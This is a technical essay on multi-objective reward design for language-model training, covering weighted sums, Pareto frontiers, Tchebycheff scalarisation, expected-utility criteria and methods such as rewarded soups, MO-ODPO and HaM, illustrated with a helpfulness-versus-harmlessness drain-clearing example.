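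*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) states the general result. Under its assumptions, which cover KL-penalised reinforcement learning with enough exploration, each choice of weights has a unique solution, that solution is Pareto-optimal, and varying the weights reaches the whole frontier. The solution is Pareto-optimal even when a weight is zero, because a policy that dominated it would have to have the same weighted sum, which uniqueness rules out. The frontier also never curves inward, because the KL divergence of a mixture of policies is never greater than their average divergence.

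With the penalty, however, the overall size of the weights matters, because doubling all of them has the same effect as halving β. The convention that weights add up to 1 is therefore harmless only if the developer sets β separately.

Evenly spaced weights also don't give evenly spaced policies. In the table, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.34 to expected helpfulness, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only about 0.17. Jiang and colleagues derive how fast the solution moves along the frontier. Apart from a factor that depends only on w, the speed is the variance of the difference between the two rewards across the policy's responses, divided by β. In the example, that variance is about 0.80 at equal weights, when the policy often returns both A and B, and 0.03 at (0.8, 0.2), when it almost always returns A.

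Their method, SURF, estimates this speed during training and chooses weights that spread the solutions out. In Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which an agent trades the value of a treasure against travel time, evenly spaced weights produced solutions whose largest gap between neighbours was 17 times the smallest. SURF cut this ratio to 1.45 and roughly doubled the hypervolume.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to summarise Reddit posts, with separate rewards for summary quality and factual faithfulness. The gap ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9 and hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, but both differences are within the noise. The standard deviation was 5.35 for SURF's gap ratio and above 0.3 for each hypervolume. A steadier measure of uneven spacing, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Both methods used weighted sums,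 so a sparse frontier may reflect the choice of weights rather than a limit on what weighted sums can reach.

### Where the proof stops

The proof requires policies that can randomize among responses. Qiu and colleagues show that the result fails for deterministic policies, which always return the same response to a given prompt. A deterministic policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is still Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies do not maximize the sum under any weights. They demonstrate this with a bandit, a one-step problem in which an agent picks one of several actions. Likewise, if the model in the four-response example must commit to one response, always returning C is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it.

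A language model becomes deterministic when a developer has it take the most probable token at every step instead of sampling at random. An idealised version returns the most probable whole response, which in the table is always A or B, though the reference model can change this. At equal weights, C would become the most probable response if the reference model made it more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as either A or B.

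Even without random sampling, a large set of prompts removes most of the problem. Suppose 100 prompts all have the same four reward vectors. A deterministic policy can return A for 50 of them and B for the other 50, which averages (0.5, 0.5) and beats returning C every time. More generally, with k rewards, a policy can match any achievable average while randomising on at most k prompts. With thousands of equally common prompts, making those few choices deterministic barely changes the average. The dents matter mainly when the developer cares about only a few prompts, or about each prompt separately.

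A different problem arises when a network can't represent every mix of answers, because a weighted sum may then miss some Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose a policy places the drain answers on a scale from bold to cautious, in the order A, C, B, and can spread its probability over at most two neighbouring answers. It can mix A with C or C with B, but not A with B. Always returning C is Pareto-optimal within this class, but under every weighted sum, A or B still scores higher than C.

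Abdolmaleki and colleagues support the common claim with an experiment on a bandit whose actions are real numbers and whose reward vectors trace a dented curve. The weighted sum found only the ends of the curve, whatever the weights. Their method, DiME, found solutions along all of it. DiME computes a separately improved policy for each reward and fits a single policy to their weighted average. It is useful to someone who wants actions in the middle of the curve. But a random choice between actions on either side of a dent gives higher expected values of both rewards than an action inside it, so the weighted sum missed nothing that is Pareto-optimal among unrestricted policies.

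Not every restricted class causes trouble. Grand-Clément describes a problem in which the two objectives assume different consequences for the same action, and the policy must use the same probability x at every step. The achievable vectors are

( 2x/(1 + x), 8(1 − x)/(2 − x) ) for x between 0 and 1.

These points form a curve that bulges outwards. The set isn't convex, but every point on the curve is best under some weights. Convexity is therefore not necessary for a weighted sum to reach every Pareto-optimal policy, although it is sufficient. Weighted sums fail only where the frontier curves inwards. Standard RLHF also avoids the complication in this example, because all the reward models score the same text.

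The proof concerns the best policy for given weights, which training may not find. The weighted sum is linear in the response probabilities but not in the network's parameters, so gradient training can stall at a policy that no small change improves. Sampling can also limit training. If the starting model practically never refuses, no sampled group contains B, so a heavier weight on harmlessness can't reinforce it. The KL formula has the same limit because it multiplies each response's reference probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

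Ambadkar and colleagues provide evidence that such obstacles matter. In their robot benchmarks, the gradients of the separate objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. D³PO uses ordinary weights throughout, yet found broader frontiers than the earlier methods they tested. They conclude that optimisation bottlenecks play a significant role. The improvement fits poorly with their statement that weighted sums are confined to convex regions, because D³PO still uses weighted sums.

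### Tossing a coin between two models

A deployer can restore the convexity of the set of achievable expected rewards without retraining, by randomly choosing which model answers each request. For example, if one model mostly gives full answers and another mostly refuses, the expected rewards of the mixture lie on the straight line between the two models' reward vectors. Changing the probability of choosing each model can reach any point on that line, even if no single network can achieve the same rewards. With k rewards, at most k models are enough to match any point on the frontier of the combined system.

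The reply works if the developer cares about averages, but it has practical drawbacks. The deployer has to store and maintain several models, and two users with the same question may get opposite treatment. Grand-Clément notes that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as healthcare. In the drain example, half of the users would receive hazardous instructions and the other half nothing useful. A developer who would rather give everyone the partial answer is applying a non-linear utility to single responses, and results about expected reward vectors can't settle whether that preference is right.

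### Minimising the largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarisation, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, avoids both dents and ties. It starts from an ideal point z, whose entries are the highest values each reward can reach on its own. No policy usually achieves all of them together. The method then chooses the policy that minimises

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ),

the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. Qiu and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each zᵢ, so that no shortfall is exactly zero.

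If the policy has to return one response, the ideal point in the four-response example is (1, 1). With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B, 0.35 for D and 0.3 for C, so C ranks first. C stays first for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

If the policy can choose at random between A and B, the method selects a mix of the two instead. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the policy returns A with probability p. The weighted shortfalls are 0.6(1 − p) and 0.4p. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.6. The expected rewards are then (0.6, 0.4). In this example, the probability of A always equals the weight on helpfulness, so each mix is selected by different weights, whereas with a plain weighted sum all the mixes are optimal under the same weights.

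Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the positive weights in the Tchebycheff rule reaches every weakly Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones, and that a unique minimiser is Pareto-optimal. When there are several minimisers, some may be dominated. Grand-Clément shows the same problem in a closely related rule, which maximises the lowest expected reward. In one of his examples, every reward vector from (1, 1) to (1, 2) has a minimum of 1, so the rule ties them, although (1, 2) dominates the rest. Choosing the tied policy with the highest unweighted sum of rewards solves this. Qiu and colleagues also study a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule, in which positive weights guarantee Pareto optimality.

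A maximum has corners where its gradient jumps, so training on it directly is awkward. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem using a second set of weights u, non-negative and adding up to 1:

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) = max over u of the sum of uᵢwᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ).

The algorithm alternates between moving u towards the rewards with the largest shortfalls and improving the policy on a weighted sum with weights uᵢwᵢ. The number of samples it needs to bring the objective within ε of its best value grows roughly as 1/ε². It covers only policies that can randomise, and the paper leaves the deterministic case open.

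*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows a similar reduction for maximising the lowest expected reward. With the right weights, an ordinary value calculation on the weighted sum gives the optimal value, and finding those weights is a convex problem. In both cases, optimising under the non-linear rule amounts to finding the right weighted sum.

### The implied-weights argument

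This suggests a general argument against treating Pareto-based training as an alternative to scalarisation:

- Mixing makes the set of achievable expected rewards convex.
- Every Pareto-optimal policy in a convex set is best under some non-negative weights.
- A method that ends at such a policy has done what a weighted sum with those weights would have done.
- Pareto-based training is therefore scalarisation with hidden weights, and a developer would do better to choose them openly.

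The convexity premise fails for a deterministic policy or a restricted network. No choice of weights makes a model that always returns C optimal within its class. A coin toss between two models would do better only if average rewards are all that matter, an assumption that a developer who prefers C may reject.

The existence of weights is harder to dispute, but they may tell us little about the developer's priorities. A policy that always returns A is best for every weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 1, so we can't infer from the policy which of those weights the developer had in mind. All the mixes of A and B share the weights (0.5, 0.5). In the Tchebycheff example, the implied weights are equal because they are proportional to the products of the developer's weights, (0.6, 0.4), and the second set, which settles at (0.4, 0.6). Training on the implied weights alone would leave every mix tied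 and give no reason to stop at 60% A.

With a KL penalty, the argument is much stronger, because the weights can be calculated from the model's probabilities if training has reached the optimum. At the optimum with a uniform reference, the log of P(A)/P(B) is the difference between the two weights divided by β. In the third row of the table, the probabilities are 0.757 and 0.102. The log of their ratio is about 2, so with β = 0.1 the weights differ by 0.2. If they add up to 1, they are (0.6, 0.4).

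That condition also weakens the claim that the two kinds of training do the same thing. A policy short of the frontier is dominated, and no set of positive weights makes it best. Even for a policy on the frontier, choosing the right weights in advance requires knowing where on the frontier the policy will end. Two methods with the same global optimum can also stop at different local optima. A method that changes its weights during training, or accepts only certain updates, may reach policies that training with the final weights from the start would not.

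An objective built from dominance alone still does not choose among Pareto-optimal policies. Qiu and colleagues analyse one such objective, the Pareto suboptimality gap, which is the smallest amount that, added to each of a policy's expected rewards, would leave no Pareto-optimal policy better on every reward. In the four-response example, the gap is 0.2 for a policy that always returns D, 0.1 for one that always returns C, and zero for every mix of A and B. They prove that the gap is zero exactly when a policy is weakly Pareto-optimal. They also prove that an equivalent formula contains weights, which are set by an inner minimisation instead of by the developer. Training on this gap could therefore stop at constant refusals, constant hazardous answers or anything between them, depending on where it started and which responses it sampled.

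## Non-dominated responses and non-dominated policies

A developer who wants a model to "stay non-dominated" could want it to return only non-dominated responses, or could want its policy to be Pareto-optimal. These aims can conflict because the partial answer C is a non-dominated response, but always returning it is worse on average than tossing a coin to choose between the hazardous answer A and the refusal B.

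Each user gets only one response, so the policy they should want depends on whether a good average can make up for bad individual answers.

### Acceptable trades can add up badly

A policy that is free to choose any response, with no KL penalty, can't be Pareto-optimal if it ever returns a dominated one. Switching to the response that dominates it would raise one average and lower none. (With the penalty, the best policy still returns D occasionally.)

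The reverse doesn't hold, and coin tosses are only one reason. Suppose a model answers two equally common prompts and has two possible responses to each.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | 1 | 0.9 |
| First | Q | 0 | 1 |
| Second | R | 1 | 0 |
| Second | S | 0.9 | 1 |

All four responses are non-dominated for their own prompt. But a policy that returns Q and R averages (0.5, 0.5), while one that returns P and S averages (0.95, 0.95). Returning Q gives up all helpfulness for 0.1 of harmlessness, and returning R does the reverse. No single pair of weights would justify both trades, but comparing responses within each prompt can't detect the inconsistency.

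This policy is wasteful. S dominates Q and P dominates R, so P and S together are better under any trade-off that applies equally to both prompts. In the drain example, by contrast, neither A nor B dominates C, and the coin toss does better only because the average combines A's helpfulness with B's harmlessness.

### Average utility and the utility of the average

A utility function u turns a reward vector into a number that measures how much someone values it. It is a form of scalarisation, and here it never falls when a reward rises. One can apply it before or after averaging:

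- expected utility: E[ u(r(x, y)) ]
- utility of the expected rewards: u( E[r(x, y)] )

The literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning calls these expected scalarised returns and scalarised expected returns. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which the better action depends on whether we average before or after applying the utility. One action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance, another always leads to (1, 1), and the utility is the product of the two rewards. If we ignore discounting, which doesn't affect the ranking, the first action's average is (1.5, 1.5), whose product is 2.25, against 1 for the second, so the first is better when we average first. But both of the first action's possible outcomes have a product of 0, so the second is better when we apply the utility first.

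The same reversal occurs in the drain example, whether the utility is the minimum of the two scores or their product.

| Policy | Expected rewards | Minimum of the averages | Average minimum | Product of the averages | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, equal chance | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always D | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

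A weighted sum gives the same result whether the rewards are combined before or after averaging, because averaging is linear. The average of the rewards' product minus the product of their averages is the covariance of the two rewards across the policy's responses. This covariance is −0.25 under the coin toss, where one reward is high whenever the other is low.

Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the averages when the same user relies on a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and expected utility when each run serves a different user. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) compares two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can make up for late days by arriving early on others. The other pays a fine for each late arrival, so every journey counts by itself. A patient choosing a treatment is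 like the second commuter, because they may have only one attempt.

Most people who ask how to clear a drain are in that position too, which favours expected utility. Whether expected utility favours C depends on the utility function. If half an answer is nearly worthless, the sum of the squared scores may be a better utility, and it gives A and B 1 each and C only 0.32. Randomising has no advantage under expected utility, because the policy's score is an average of the utilities of its responses, so always returning the best response is at least as good as any mixture. Under the utility of the averages, a mixture can be strictly better. Hayes and colleagues warn against accepting such mixtures where a single bad outcome is catastrophic, as when a reservoir controller has some chance of opening the gates and draining the lake.

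Standard RLHF already maximises an expected utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes its objective as users' expected utility with a KL penalty, and the objective in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) paper is the average of a combined score for each response. Pareto optimality instead compares policies by their average rewards. This suits a developer who cares about the utility of those averages, but it can reject a policy with higher expected utility.

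*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proposes a separate solution concept for expected utility. The standard tool for such comparisons is stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions of outcomes. One policy has at least as high an expected utility as another under every increasing utility exactly when moving probability only to vectors that are at least as high in every dimension can turn the second policy's distribution of reward vectors into the first's. By this test, the policy that returns P and S still beats the one that returns Q and R. The coin toss no longer beats C, because moving probability from C to A or B lowers one of the rewards. For a single prompt, no policy beats one that returns only non-dominated responses, so the response-level aim is coherent when the utility is unknown and applies to single responses.

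Both criteria can also apply to the same model. An operator's computing bill depends on average response length, but the danger of a hazardous instruction depends on the individual response that contains it. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an employer who assigns workers to toxic tasks. A high dose on one day, a high total over a month and a high long-run average can each do harm. Limiting each one alone leads to a different schedule, and considering all three together leads to yet another.

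Their daily limit applies a utility at each step, before the rewards accumulate. *SafeSearch* (2025) does something comparable for language models that search the web. It gives unsafe final answers a negative score and scores safe ones on helpfulness, while a separate term rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones. Without that term, a model that wrote dangerous queries but gave a harmless answer would not be penalised.

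### A known utility is an ordinary reward

If a developer knows the utility of a single response, PPO or GRPO can train on u(r(x, y)) as the reward, even if u is non-linear. With the minimum as the reward, the group-relative advantages in the four-response group are −0.98 for A and B, 1.26 for C and 0.70 for D. The first update therefore reinforces the partial answers, C and D, and discourages A and B. As A and B become rare, the group mean rises above D's reward of 0.3, and D's advantage turns negative.

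The formula for the best KL-penalised policy still applies, with u(r(y)) in place of the weighted sum. The next table again uses β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model.

| Reward | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) | Expected rewards | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 | (0.474, 0.474) | 0.075 |
| Minimum | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.712 | 0.262 | (0.376, 0.376) | 0.363 |

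The weighted-sum policy dominates the minimum-trained policy on expected rewards, so a test for Pareto optimality would reject the minimum-trained policy. Yet that policy is nearly five times as good by the developer's own measure, and training it did not require a Pareto-based method.

The developer needs more than a ranking of the responses when training with a KL penalty, because the gaps between utilities then help determine how far the policy moves from the reference model. *The Sign Estimator* notes that without the penalty, two utilities that rank the responses identically lead to the same optimal policies.

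Hayes and colleagues point out that in tasks with rewards at many steps, non-linear utilities break the Bellman equation, which values a decision as its immediate reward plus the best achievable future reward. If u is the product, the value of gaining harmlessness later depends on how much helpfulness the agent has already accumulated, so immediate and future reward can't be valued separately. This is a serious difficulty for algorithms that learn values step by step, but it matters much less for a language model that receives one score at the end of a response, because there are no earlier rewards to add up. For a tool-using agent with rewards along the way, a program can add up each reward over the whole run and apply u once to the totals.

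### When the utility applies to averages

A utility of the averages can't be a fixed reward for each response, because the value of one response depends on what the policy does elsewhere. Write v for the policy's expected reward vector. The chain rule gives

∇u(v) = (∂u/∂v₁) ∇v₁ + … + (∂u/∂vₖ) ∇vₖ,

so each update is a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of u at the current averages. When the averages move, the weights have to follow.

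When the utility is the product of average helpfulness and average harmlessness, the weight on each objective is the current average of the other. Suppose the policy returns A 80% of the time and B otherwise. Its average helpfulness is 0.8 and its average harmlessness is 0.2, so helpfulness gets a weight of 0.2 and harmlessness a weight of 0.8. B then scores 0.8 and A scores 0.2, so training makes refusals more common. C scores 0.4, which is above the policy's average of 0.32, so an update would also reinforce C if it appeared in a sample. Once A and B are equally common, both weights are 0.5 and the policy's average score is 0.5. C still scores 0.4, which is now below average, so an update would discourage it.

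The minimum puts all the weight on the lowest average, so the weight jumps when a different average becomes the lowest. Tchebycheff scalarisation has the same problem, so Qiu and colleagues' algorithm changes its second set of weights gradually. With either method, the developer has to estimate the averages over the whole range of prompts, since a group of responses to one prompt gives only the averages for that prompt.

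It is easy to confuse the utility of an average outcome with the average utility of the outcomes. Shi (2026), in *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits*, studies devices that measure several network connections and then use one. When the preference is known, the algorithm picks the connection with the highest utility in its latest measurement. Shi defines the loss in each round as the utility of the best connection's average performance minus the utility of the outcome obtained. Suppose there is only one connection, its outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal chance, and the utility is the minimum of the two values. The utility of the average is 0.5 and the utility of every outcome is 0, so the total loss grows by 0.5 each round even though the device has no better choice. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's bound, which grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

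### What arguments against scalar rewards show

Hayes and colleagues give five reasons not to reduce several objectives to a hand-made scalar reward. Only one, that a sum of scalar rewards over time can't express every preference, concerns the form of the reward. When each response receives a single score, this is an argument against a weighted sum of the objectives, but not against their minimum or product.

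The other four apply to any formula fixed in advance:

- Engineers adjust the reward half-blindly until the behaviour looks acceptable, and may miss much better options.
- They end up making trade-offs that belong to the people affected.
- A drop of 3.451 in a single score explains little about why a robot broke a vase.
- People change their minds.

As evidence for the first, they cite two studies of a clutch controller. The original study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results, but a later study that tried several utility functions found better controllers.

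These are good reasons to keep the scores separate, train several policies and let people choose among the results, but they don't show that a policy update should use dominance once someone has chosen a utility. Similarly, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that RLHF on a fixed reward improves expected performance when the objective is stable and the reward matches it, and that separate criteria become relevant when their weights vary between contexts or over time.

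In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) object that collapsing several criteria into one scalar obscures the trade-offs, but they still use ordinary scalar training to update their policies. They learn a separate reward model from each teacher's preferences, then train each policy on a weighted sum of those rewards. They don't mix the teachers' feedback before learning the rewards, and they don't commit to a single set of weights.

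### Non-linear rewards in practice

Weighted sums remain common in safety training. For example, *SAVeR²* (2026) adds weighted rewards for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a main safety reward, and reports the best safety results when the three weights are equal. Several developers have used non-linear rules instead, but each of these rules has its own faults.

Llama 2 used a piecewise rule to combine safety and helpfulness scores. Meta tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. In the drain example, if the prompt is untagged, A, B, C and D get rewards of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.3, so the partial answer ranks first. If the prompt is tagged, the rewards are 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the flat refusal ranks first because helpfulness doesn't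 count.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold caught were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones (a recall of 0.55). On an untagged prompt, any unsafe response it missed was rewarded only for helpfulness.

The piecewise rule can also contradict dominance. On an untagged prompt, a response with helpfulness 0.05 and safety 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14. A response with helpfulness 0.10 and safety 0.16 is better on both scores, but its safety score crosses the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score of 0.10. The reversal requires a helpfulness score below 0.15, so it affects unhelpful responses most.

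OpenAI's rule in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, with intermediate safety scores for borderline violations. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5 and compared the overall approach with refusal training on about 9,000 prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic. In a controlled comparison, the new approach was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The two models also differed in their supervised training examples, so the comparison doesn't establish that multiplying the scores works better than taking a weighted sum.

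A product also depends on where each score's zero lies, which is arbitrary for learned rewards. If every score in the drain example rises by 5, the products become 30 for A and B, 29.16 for C and 28.09 for D, so C drops from first place to third. Ranking by the minimum score is unaffected when all scores rise by the same amount, but it can change when only one reward's scores rise. If only harmlessness rises by 1, A becomes (1, 1) and has the highest minimum.

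*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) offers a way round this problem. It replaces each reward r with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is a reference score for the same prompt and σ is the logistic function, and then adds the results. Subtracting the reference cancels any constant in the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to one with the reference score. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, so a response scores well only if it is good on every property, which the paper describes as a logical AND. If one response is 3 above the reference on helpfulness and 3 below it on harmlessness, and another matches the reference on both, their plain sums are equal. Their transformed sums are about −3.10 and −1.39, so the balanced response wins. *Utility-inspired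 Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) looks for suitable curves in economics, drawing on the Inada conditions, under which an extra unit is worth most to someone who has almost nothing and very little to someone who has plenty.

Multiplication can also let one failure reduce the whole reward to zero. The reward in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) adds scores for safety and for complying with sensitive but permissible requests, subtracts 0.4 for each fault in retrieving safety rules, and multiplies the total by factors for hallucination and format. A response that pretends to have retrieved a rule gets zero. Taken literally, though, the formula gives −0.4 to an unsafe answer with one retrieval fault, so the response that pretends scores higher.

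The more serious weakness of gates, products and minimums is that they may give no signal when every candidate fails. If a GRPO group contains only copies of A and B, the minimum and the product are zero for every response, so every advantage is zero too. The same happens under OpenAI's rule if every response is plainly unsafe, even if some are much more helpful. Suppose a reward requires a response to pass three independent checks, each of which 30% of responses pass. Only 2.7% of responses pass all three, so about 65% of groups of 16 contain no response that does. Yet for any one check, 99.7% of groups contain at least one response that passes.

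The separate scores can therefore be useful for learning even if the developer knows exactly which utility to maximise. One simple fix is to add a small multiple of the plain sum to the minimum. With a factor of 0.1, A scores 0.1, C scores 0.48 and a response at (0, 0) still scores 0, so the policy can learn from a group of failures. However, training then also reinforces the hazardous answer whenever the rest of its group is worse.

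## Training one model for many trade-offs

A developer has to choose a utility or a set of weights before training on it, and often can't do so yet. Users disagree about how cautious an answer should be, and a company may want to see which trade-offs a model can achieve before settling on one. Training a separate model for every possibility soon becomes too expensive. If the weights are multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 11 possible combinations for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

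Several methods try to cover the range of trade-offs in one round of training. Some take the weights after training, with each user request. Others take no weights and produce a varied set of models or answers from which a person or a program can choose. Most of these methods still compute weighted sums at some point.

### Averaging the parameters of specialist models

Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, needs one training run per reward. As Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, explain, the developer trains a specialist on each reward. When a request arrives with weights w, the deployer builds a new model with parameters

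θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ,

where θᵢ is the full list of parameters of the specialist for reward i. This is a weighted sum of parameters, and no specialist ever trains on a weighted sum of rewards.

Averaging the specialists' parameters can work because they all start from the same model. Networks with a common starting point often keep working along the straight line between their parameters, a property called linear mode connectivity. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that outputs nonsense.

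Averaging the specialists is exactly right in one idealised case, where the policy for the drain question has one adjustable number per response, the logarithm of that response's probability up to a constant. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy then gives the specialist for reward i the numbers rᵢ(y)/β + log π₀(y). Averaging the specialists with weights w gives w · r(y)/β + log π₀(y), which are the numbers for the best policy under the weighted sum.

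With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the helpfulness specialist returns the hazardous answer A 99.7% of the time, and the harmlessness specialist returns the refusal B equally often. Averaging their parameters equally gives a model that returns the partial answer C 14.7% of the time. Tossing a coin between the two specialists would return C only 0.2% of the time, so averaging parameters gives very different results from mixing outputs. In a real language model, log-probabilities depend non-linearly on the parameters, so the average only approximates the model that weighted-sum training would produce.

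The specialist models must share an architecture, and the deployer must merge their parameters again for each new set of objective weights. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that this merging takes a lot of computation when every request can have its own weights.

### Writing the weights into the input

Gupta and colleagues instead train a single model that reads the weights. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps for each prompt:

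1. Draw random weights that add up to 1, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Add them to the prompt as text, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
3. Sample two responses from the current model.
4. Score both responses on every reward, showing the reward models the original prompt without the weights.
5. Compute each response's weighted sum and label the higher one as preferred.
6. Update the model on this pair.

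The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs and needs no advantage. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, the loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ).

It falls as the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference model, compared with the other response.

MO-ODPO therefore still uses a weighted sum, though the loss depends only on which response has the larger sum. In the four-response example, C beats A only if the weight on helpfulness is below 0.4 and beats B only if that weight is above 0.6, so no requested weighting can make C preferred to both.

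Gupta and colleagues tested the method with two small PaLM 2 models from Google. They used two datasets, one with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness and the other with rewards for the quality and factual accuracy of summaries. They generated responses at 11 settings of the weights and plotted the average rewards. To keep the amount of computation similar, they trained MO-ODPO for two passes over the data and each of the two specialists in a soup for one.

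MO-ODPO's frontier dominated the frontiers of ordinary rewarded soups, a similar prompt-conditioned model trained by reinforcement learning, and Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which writes target reward values into the prompt. It did not dominate the frontier of a soup whose specialists were also trained with online DPO. That soup had the widest frontier and the highest score on each individual reward, although Gupta and colleagues judge its trade-offs to be worse. The abstract's statement that MO-ODPO "Pareto-dominates existing baselines" omits this exception.

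Those plots use the same reward models as training, so they could reflect policies exploiting those models' errors. To check this, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than the baselines'. Its lead was smallest over the other prompt-conditioned model, so the conditioning itself may account for much of its advantage over soups.

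A conditioned model can also fail to produce the trade-off requested. MO-ODPO draws reward weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how extreme they are. With α = 1, all sets of weights are equally likely. Lower values favour putting nearly all the weight on one reward, and higher values favour near-equal weights. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the summaries, a high α produced responses clustered around one trade-off, whatever weights were requested. The best α was 1.0 for the helpfulness and harmlessness data and 0.7 for the summaries, so a developer may have to tune the distribution for each task.

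Equal changes in the weights produce unequal changes in behaviour, so Jiang and colleagues suggest letting users specify a position along the frontier instead. If a user asked for the point halfway along its length, the system would find the weights that produce it.

In *HyperDPO*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues also draw random weights for each update, but they supply them through a mask on a learned prefix, and the mask can take continuous values. The loss is a weighted sum of one preference loss per objective, plus a penalty that depends on the angle between the weights and the vector of losses. The penalty links each set of weights to a direction in the space of losses, which could help a restricted network reach points in dents of the Pareto front that a weighted sum would miss.

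HyperDPO also lets a deployer change the strength of the KL penalty after training. If s is the trained model's score for a response and s₀ the base model's, multiplying β by c should give

(1 − 1/c) · s₀ + (1/c) · s,

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Doubling the penalty, for example, amounts to averaging the trained and base scores. The relation holds because the best KL-penalised policy's departure from the reference, measured in log-probabilities, is proportional to 1/β.

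Gupta and colleagues discuss Panacea alongside soups and other parameter-based methods. Panacea trains on several objectives together and learns a low-rank update, which is a compact correction to the network's large weight matrices. It factors this update with singular value decomposition, which separates a matrix into directions and the strength of each.

### Training several models as a set

Soups and conditioned models help only users who can express what they want as weights. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that people often can't, and that showing them several distinct models is better. Training each model separately on random weights can produce near-duplicates, because two draws may be similar or different weights may lead to nearly the same policy. Their method, HaM, trains the models jointly and rewards the set for the area it covers.

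HaM gives one language model several output heads, each of which acts as a separate policy. For reward j, it measures a head with parameters θ by

Lⱼ(θ) = E[ rⱼ(x, y) · log p(y | x; θ) ],

where the average is over prompts and responses in a fixed dataset and each reward lies between 0 and 1. A head does well if it gives high probability to the responses that score well on that reward. Because log-probabilities are negative, HaM rescales the result to max((Lⱼ + z)/z, 0), where z is a positive number that the developer chooses.

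Each head is represented by a point with one coordinate per reward. With two rewards, the point is the top right corner of a rectangle that starts at (0, 0). HaM maximises the total area that the heads' rectangles cover. For two heads, this is the sum of the two areas minus their overlap, so the total can grow when the points move outwards or apart. With more than two rewards, the area becomes a hypervolume. The calculation doesn't weight the rewards.

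A set of K heads has 2ᴷ − 1 non-empty subsets, and the exact formula adds or subtracts an overlap term for each. That is 31 terms for five heads, the default in the experiments, but more than a million for twenty. Each added head needs little storage because the heads share every layer except the last.

HaM's frontier shows trade-offs between the Lⱼ, not between expected rewards. Suppose the four drain responses are equally common in the dataset and the policy is unrestricted. Each Lⱼ is then concave in the probabilities, so every Pareto-optimal head maximises a weighted sum of the Lⱼ for some choice of weights. That head gives each response a probability proportional to the weighted sum of its rewards. D's weighted sum is always 0.3 and the four sums always total 1.7, so every such head returns D about 18% of the time, even though C dominates it. In this idealised case, HaM's heads lie on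 the same frontier that weighted sums of the Lⱼ would reach, and the hypervolume only determines how they spread out along it.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with RiC and with five models trained on fixed weighted sums. They used OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters and three pairs of rewards, such as harmlessness and humour. HaM's frontier dominated RiC's in six of the nine plots, and it also dominated the weighted-sum frontier in six. With three rewards, it dominated both in two of three plots.

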